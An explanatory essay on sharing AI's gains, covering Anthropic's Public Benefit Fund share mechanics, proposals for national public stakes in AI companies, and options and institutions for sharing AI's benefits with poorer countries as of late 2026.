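A company that hands over shares early does so while a court can still force it to, and before anyone knows how much the shares will be worth. Anthropic's fund shows that the outcome also depends heavily on who receives the shares.

In October 2026 the company put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It went public in November at $83 a share. By November 23 the fund's stake was worth about $74 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

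The board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in the company's value above the baseline, but the October announcement didn't explain how to count those rises. If the company tripled in value and each step were half of the original baseline, it would pass four steps, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, and the fund could receive another 8%. If each step were instead 50% above the last one, the company would pass only two, at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline, because the third comes at 3.375. The fund could then receive another 4%.

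Anthropic's stock market filing uses the second method, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) points out. The baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first steps come at about $124.50, $187 and $280. The stock must also have closed above the mark on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. The price would have to rise fivefold to reach the fourth step. If it rose tenfold and the board chose to add the full amount at every step, the fund could hold roughly 15% of the company.

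The board also controls what the fund already has. Until it approves a governance structure, the board decides who gets what and may sell the shares or give them away. According to the filing, the shares don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while Anthropic's subsidiary holds them. In effect, the company has transferred stock to itself, and nobody outside the company has a claim on it.

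Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial check on the board. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Those directors might well insist that the fund spend its money properly. But they could also decide that the company needs the shares more, and no outside beneficiary could sue them over it. The fund's shares carry no votes, although they would generally gain votes if the fund transferred them to an independent charity.

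Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company rather than a charity for the fund so that it could switch between forms of giving. It says, for example, that workers who lose out because of AI may need bolder help than existing programmes offer. The choice makes some sense, since an ordinary American charity could not make some of the direct payments to individuals that Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic also contrasts the fund with the growing stock awards that technology companies often promise their executives.

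The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure", as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported. A limited liability company has to disclose less than a foundation and doesn't have to pay out 5% a year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present commitment. Anthropic can't claim a tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, which gives it one financial reason to let go of them.

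On October 18, Anthropic said the 5% was subject to stockholder approval. In a filing eight days later, it described the shares as already contributed and didn't mention a vote. Token Runner could not confirm that one had taken place. As of late November, the company had not published the fund's governance rules or a timetable for spending, but it promised details in the coming months.

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but most of that comes from other promises. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. As Canelakes noted, the filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company matches each share with up to three more. Anything that reaches a donor-advised fund, an account run by an outside charity, no longer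 belongs to the donor, and nobody can take it back. It can stay there for years, however, because such funds have no yearly payout requirement.

A binding version of Anthropic's fund wouldn't be hard to design. The company would give the shares irrevocably to an independent body, and a formula, rather than the board, would determine when to add more. This would turn Anthropic's plan into a commitment, but the company would lose the flexibility it wants.

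### Law: public stakes in AI companies

Legislation can bind a company without its consent. It can also fix some weaknesses of contracts, for instance by allowing penalties for breaking a windfall pledge or giving a public official the right to sue. The main American proposals would go further by making the public a shareholder.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to hold assets for the country's people. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, the fund would have a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay its returns directly to people, whether or not they own any investments. Altman has discussed sharing AI companies' equity with lawmakers from both parties, and OpenAI has reportedly offered a stake of 1% to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would give the public 50%.

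The sizes are easier to compare in dollars. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. Suppose that a fund held part of it and paid out 4% of the stake's value each year:

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American | If shared by everyone in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 billion | about $2 | 7 cents |
| 5% | $75 billion | about $9 | 37 cents |
| 50% | $750 billion | about $88 | $3.66 |

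At today's values, a 1% to 5% stake in one company would give each person almost nothing. Stakes in several companies would pay more, as would a stake in a company that grew tenfold.

The case for a small stake is that it is cheap enough for companies to accept and could start soon. It also works like insurance, because it pays most if AI companies do extremely well, which is probably when the most people will have lost their jobs to AI. A fund that owned many companies would be better insurance than a stake in OpenAI alone, since nobody knows which company will do best. The case for a 50% stake is that the payments have to be large to replace lost wages, and that a company offering 5% may be hoping to avoid something more expensive.

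Investors have the most obvious objection to the larger stake. To give the public half by creating new shares, a company would have to double its number of shares, which would halve each existing owner's part. Anyone who funded a new AI company under that rule would bear all of the cost and receive half of the gain, so some would invest in something else or in another country. A 5% stake would need only about 5.3% more shares, which investors would probably tolerate. The 50% plan would almost certainly also face a constitutional challenge, because the United States must pay compensation when it takes private property.

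A government that owns shares also has a conflict of interest. It would be regulating the safety of companies whose profits fund its payments to voters, and a rule that delayed a dangerous product would reduce those payments. The problem grows with the size of the stake. Non-voting shares would keep officials from running the companies but would not remove the conflict. Even half of the shares might not give the government control. At Anthropic, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust chooses most of the directors.

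The public would also share the losses. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, a fall of 21%. If the government had received its shares for free, a fall would only reduce the payments, though that would still hurt people who relied on them. If it had bought the shares with public money, taxpayers could lose that money.

Neither OpenAI's fund nor the Sanders bill had become law by early December 2026. The White House has also shown an interest in AI shares and may not need to wait for Congress. In August 2025 the federal government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Citizens have no right to be paid from a stake the government acquires this way.

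Even a law that promises payments may not guarantee them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), ruling that the payment depended on the legislature's yearly budget. Residents could still vote against the politicians responsible.

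People in other countries could not rely on a national fund, because it pays only that nation's people. An American fund would leave out about 96% of humanity, including most of the people whom OpenAI's charter promised to benefit. Congress could set aside part of the fund for foreigners, but it would have to uphold that decision whenever American voters wanted the money back.

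## Sharing AI's benefits between countries

Governments and companies could also share AI's gains directly with other countries, rather than relying on a national fund to eventually include foreigners. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares the main ways to do this. It counts any effort "to support and accelerate international access" to AI's benefits as benefit sharing, so a company that cut its prices in Ethiopia would qualify, as would a government that paid for a data centre in Kenya.

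### What the sharing is for

Supporters of sharing have different goals, so a scheme that satisfies one group may not satisfy another. Some want faster growth and better public services in poor countries, and for them cheap access to a foreign AI system may be enough, just as a farmer can use a weather forecast without owning a satellite.

Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside control. Cheap access could make this harder, because if a country's hospitals and tax offices come to rely on a foreign system, the supplier can threaten to switch it off. A scheme with this aim has to pay for local engineers, data and computing power, even when buying a finished system would cost less.

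Governments that host leading AI companies, chiefly those of the United States and China, have their own reasons to share AI's benefits, since sharing can win them customers, allies and support for safety rules. They will therefore want to attach conditions and keep the power to withdraw what they give. Dennis and colleagues point out that this power looks useful to a giver with strategic aims but harmful to a recipient that wants independence.

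The right design also depends on how capable AI becomes. The Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on sharing AI's gains, argues that if AI can soon do nearly all economic work, poor countries will need guaranteed access and a share of the wealth more than new capabilities of their own. That seems right as far as growth is concerned, but a country with no capacity of its own would have little to fall back on if the supplier didn't honour the guarantee.

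A hypothetical country shows how the options differ in practice. It has 20 million people, an average income of $800 a year and 2,000 rural clinics. Its electricity often fails, it has few engineers, and its government, like those of 84% of the least developed countries in 2024, has no AI strategy. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) uses five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and this country belongs in the lowest.

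### Computing power, data and training

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves roughly 5% for all other countries. Governments could pool money to build shared computers and grant time on them, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, also suggests CERN as a model. Governments, charities or cloud companies could instead subsidise computing for developers in poor countries.

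Suppose a donor sends the hypothetical country a thousand advanced chips. With cooling, they would need roughly a megawatt of steady electricity, which the country doesn't have. Cloud credits would suit the country better, because the chips stay in a data centre abroad. The UN report likewise recommends a small amount of local computing plus cloud services for countries at this stage. According to the report, taxes, aid or philanthropy would fund this, since the returns are too low to attract private investors.

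With the credits, a small team could adapt a freely available model to the national language, but it would also need a good collection of text and speech in that language and engineers who stay in the country. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so training alone may supply richer countries with staff. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend creating attractive local jobs as well. The country could also earn money by licensing its data through a trust that collects a percentage of the revenue.

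If this works, the country gets software that fits its own needs and people who can judge what foreign companies offer it. But each part is of little use without the others, which makes this the hardest kind of sharing to do well. A donor can also cancel cloud credits. Making chips domestically is not a realistic way to avoid this risk, although assembling them or running data centres might be.

Security gives leading states another reason to hold back. Someone could use shared computers to build cyberweapons or to help design biological ones. Cloud companies could check what kind of work their customers are running, but similar controls inside the chips themselves still need a lot of research. Chips sent abroad are also chips that leading developers can't use, so sharing on a large scale might delay discoveries that would have helped everyone. (Some researchers would welcome the delay, because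 it leaves more time for safety work.)

### Access to finished systems

AI companies can lower their prices in poor countries, governments can subsidise users, and developers can release models for anyone to download. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a new body that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly.

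In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That would be 30% of an average income in a hypothetical poor country. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer countries because it is profitable, but an AI company that loses money on its users is less able to do so. Customers in rich countries could also use software that disguises their location to buy at the lower price.

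However, the country could buy a subscription for each of its 2,000 clinics instead of every citizen. This would cost $480,000 a year, or 2.4 cents per inhabitant. Internet access is a far bigger obstacle. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of urban residents but only 12% of rural ones had internet access. If the clinics are no better connected than the rural people around them, about 240 could use the system. This is why Dennis and colleagues want rich countries to fund basic digital infrastructure now. It carries few risks, and almost every other kind of sharing depends on it.

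Even a connected clinic might get poor advice from an AI system. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. The health ministry would need to test the system with native speakers before nurses relied on it. The panel did find documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. Such narrow tools are also harder to misuse than general ones.

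Leading chatbots are available in most countries, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free models, and the cost of using AI is falling fast. Sceptics may therefore ask whether anyone needs to organise the sharing of AI's benefits, an objection that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. It seems mostly right about price, but falling prices don't provide mobile phone coverage or models trained in languages that few paying customers speak.

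The supplier, or the government that regulates it, can also end access at any time. A downloaded model avoids this problem because nobody can take it back, but that means criminals can keep it too.

### Money

Sharing money requires the least from the recipient. The money could come from companies, through a promise such as the Windfall Clause, or from governments that tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Another proposal is an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world. This would provide the same kind of insurance as a national public wealth fund, but across borders.

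If a fund gave the hypothetical country $10 per person each year, the country would receive $200 million annually, which is 1.25% of its national income and more than 400 times the cost of the clinic subscriptions. The main advantage of money over chips or software is that the government could choose how to use it. It could build power lines and phone masts, or pay for something unrelated to AI that its people need more.

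It also creates a dispute over who should receive the payments. If they go to the government, officials may divert them. If foreigners send them straight to households, the government may reasonably object to outsiders deciding how to spend a sum that matters to the whole economy.

The larger difficulty is finding someone to pay. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries exceeded that target. Rich countries would be as reluctant to share the revenue from a tax on AI profits, and a public wealth fund at home would compete for that money.

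For this country, spending on electricity and internet connections would probably do the most good at first, followed by narrow AI tools for clinics and farms. Computing credits would become useful once it had people who could use them. This order makes sense for economic growth, but it would delay self-determination because the country would depend on foreign systems for years before it could build alternatives.

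### The Oxford framework: access under conditions of safety

Dennis and colleagues treat misuse as a risk of sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) goes further by defining benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and training, and with non-proliferation, which means preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries of the "Global Majority", a term for the developing world, must have in place before they can benefit.

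The UN's tiers give an idea of what such preparation involves. To leave the lowest tier, the hypothetical country would need a minimum of computing, data and skills, and the ability to reuse existing models. It would also need a national strategy and an AI centre to manage shared resources and lead training.

A workshop at Oxford turned the approach into proposals for institutions, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) put forward ahead of the summit that India hosted in February 2026:

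- A public infrastructure initiative would offer models, datasets and computing credits, with its first hub at India's national supercomputers. It would also train government teams from partner countries.
- Researchers from developing countries would lead a review of the good and harm that AI does there once it is in use.
- Patent pools, which have widened access to medicines, would make important AI techniques cheaper to license.
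- Countries with a shared need, such as computing power or a reliable electricity grid, would form coalitions across the usual divide between North and South.

These proposals reconcile access with safety fairly easily for small models. A model that helps farmers identify a crop disease, for example, can be free to everyone. This is harder for the most capable general systems, because the same capabilities make them both valuable and dangerous. Dennis and colleagues suggest "structured access" for these systems, in which people use a model through the developer's servers and the developer limits what they can do with it.

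Sharing small models freely and large ones under supervision would prevent much misuse, but it would also keep developing countries a step behind. Somebody would also have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If the leading states decide alone, they could use non-proliferation to protect their companies from competition. Recipient countries would need a real say in the decision for the safety condition to seem fair.

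### Benefits in return for safety

Altruism has persuaded few governments to meet the aid target, so some writers appeal to self-interest. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay addressed to American policymakers, argues that sharing money or monitored access to advanced models could enable agreements that make every participant safer. A dangerous system built in one country can harm people in every country. The shared benefits would compensate countries that give up building such systems.

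Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Proposals for AI vary a lot in how firmly they would commit countries to sharing benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would have a single international body develop advanced AI and distribute the gains among its member states, so a country would have to join to receive them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) only calls for states to "collaborate in good-faith" on ways to distribute benefits, so a government could comply by attending meetings, without sharing anything.

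The race to build AI also depends on whether the leading country shares money or technology. Sharing money can ease the race by making it less bad to lose, as in the model of Bova and colleagues. Sharing technology can intensify the race, because it brings a trailing country closer to the leader and may tempt that country to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out.

Recipients may stop complying once they have been paid. Suppose a country could gain $1 billion by breaking an agreement, and the leader offers benefits worth $2 billion. If the leader pays at once, the country can take the money and then break the agreement. If the leader instead pays $200 million a year for ten years, a country that cheated at the start would lose more than it gained. But after six payments, only $800 million is left to lose, and cheating becomes profitable. Paying in stages therefore works best without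 a fixed end date, and it works only if inspectors can detect cheating.

The leading country would also be tempted to stop sharing once it is far ahead, because it no longer needs to discourage rivals from racing and no international court can easily force it to continue. It would still have some reasons to share. Criminals or terrorists could misuse AI from any country, and American restrictions on chip exports depend on help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A leader might also share benefits to reassure competitors that it won't threaten their basic security.

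These reasons are strongest where the recipient has something the leader needs. The hypothetical country makes no chips and could not build an advanced model, so a purely strategic leader would offer it very little. It might get something in return for diplomatic support or for hosting a data centre. But a scheme built on bargaining would tend to reward countries for being potentially dangerous, and poverty alone would not qualify a country for a share.

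Recipients can ask for protection against a leader that changes its mind. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by the T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, lists options including binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. Shares or computers that the recipient already holds would protect it better than any promise of future service. But each of these protections leaves the leader with less power to punish a recipient that cheats. A leader that can cut off access can use that power to punish a breach or to demand the recipient's vote at the UN.

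As a compromise, a body that neither side controls could decide whether a breach has occurred and whether to suspend benefits. The body would need to hold some of the money or computers itself, or the leader could ignore its rulings.

Critics doubt that such a bargain would stay fair. A leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction as a "benefit". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the world safer, but it also entrenched an inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread. The Paris Peace Forum proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computers, talent and data to build their own competitive models. That could reduce dependence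 on the two leaders, though the poorest countries have little to contribute and might only exchange one supplier for another.

### What governments have done by late 2026

Governments and companies have announced sums that are small beside the need. Dennis and colleagues list several:

| Initiative | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export bank, 2020 to 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Approved financing for poorer countries to buy American AI |
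| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledged for training and wider access |
| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million | Committed to AI programmes in Africa |
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, 2024 | $1 billion | Announced for digital projects in Kenya |

None of these amounts is a record of money spent. If the American pledge of $100 million were paid in full and divided equally among the nearly 700 million people living in extreme poverty, each would receive about 14 cents.

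The UN has spent two years discussing a global fund for AI. An advisory body recommended one in September 2024, and member states asked for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, delivered a report on the options in July 2025. The UN's progress tracker, the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, marks only the delivery of that report as completed. A year later Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI training. The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

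That month Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the developing world but didn't commit any of them to a specific amount. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, also wanted buyers to have a "kill switch" for foreign AI systems. This would let a country shut down a system that misbehaves, but it wouldn't prevent a supplier from withdrawing a useful one.

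India's summit in February was the first in its series held in a developing country. Its declaration took note of a voluntary charter on widening access to AI's basic resources, which doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, credits the summit with showing how those countries' needs can be central to the agenda. It also calls for linking summit outcomes more closely to the UN's work so that they reinforce each other.

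China has built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Developing countries may get better terms if China and the United States compete to supply them, but they could also come under pressure to choose a side.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that it will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most of that agenda concerns safety, but the part about beneficial use could lead to benefit sharing if the G20's richer members agree to pay for it.
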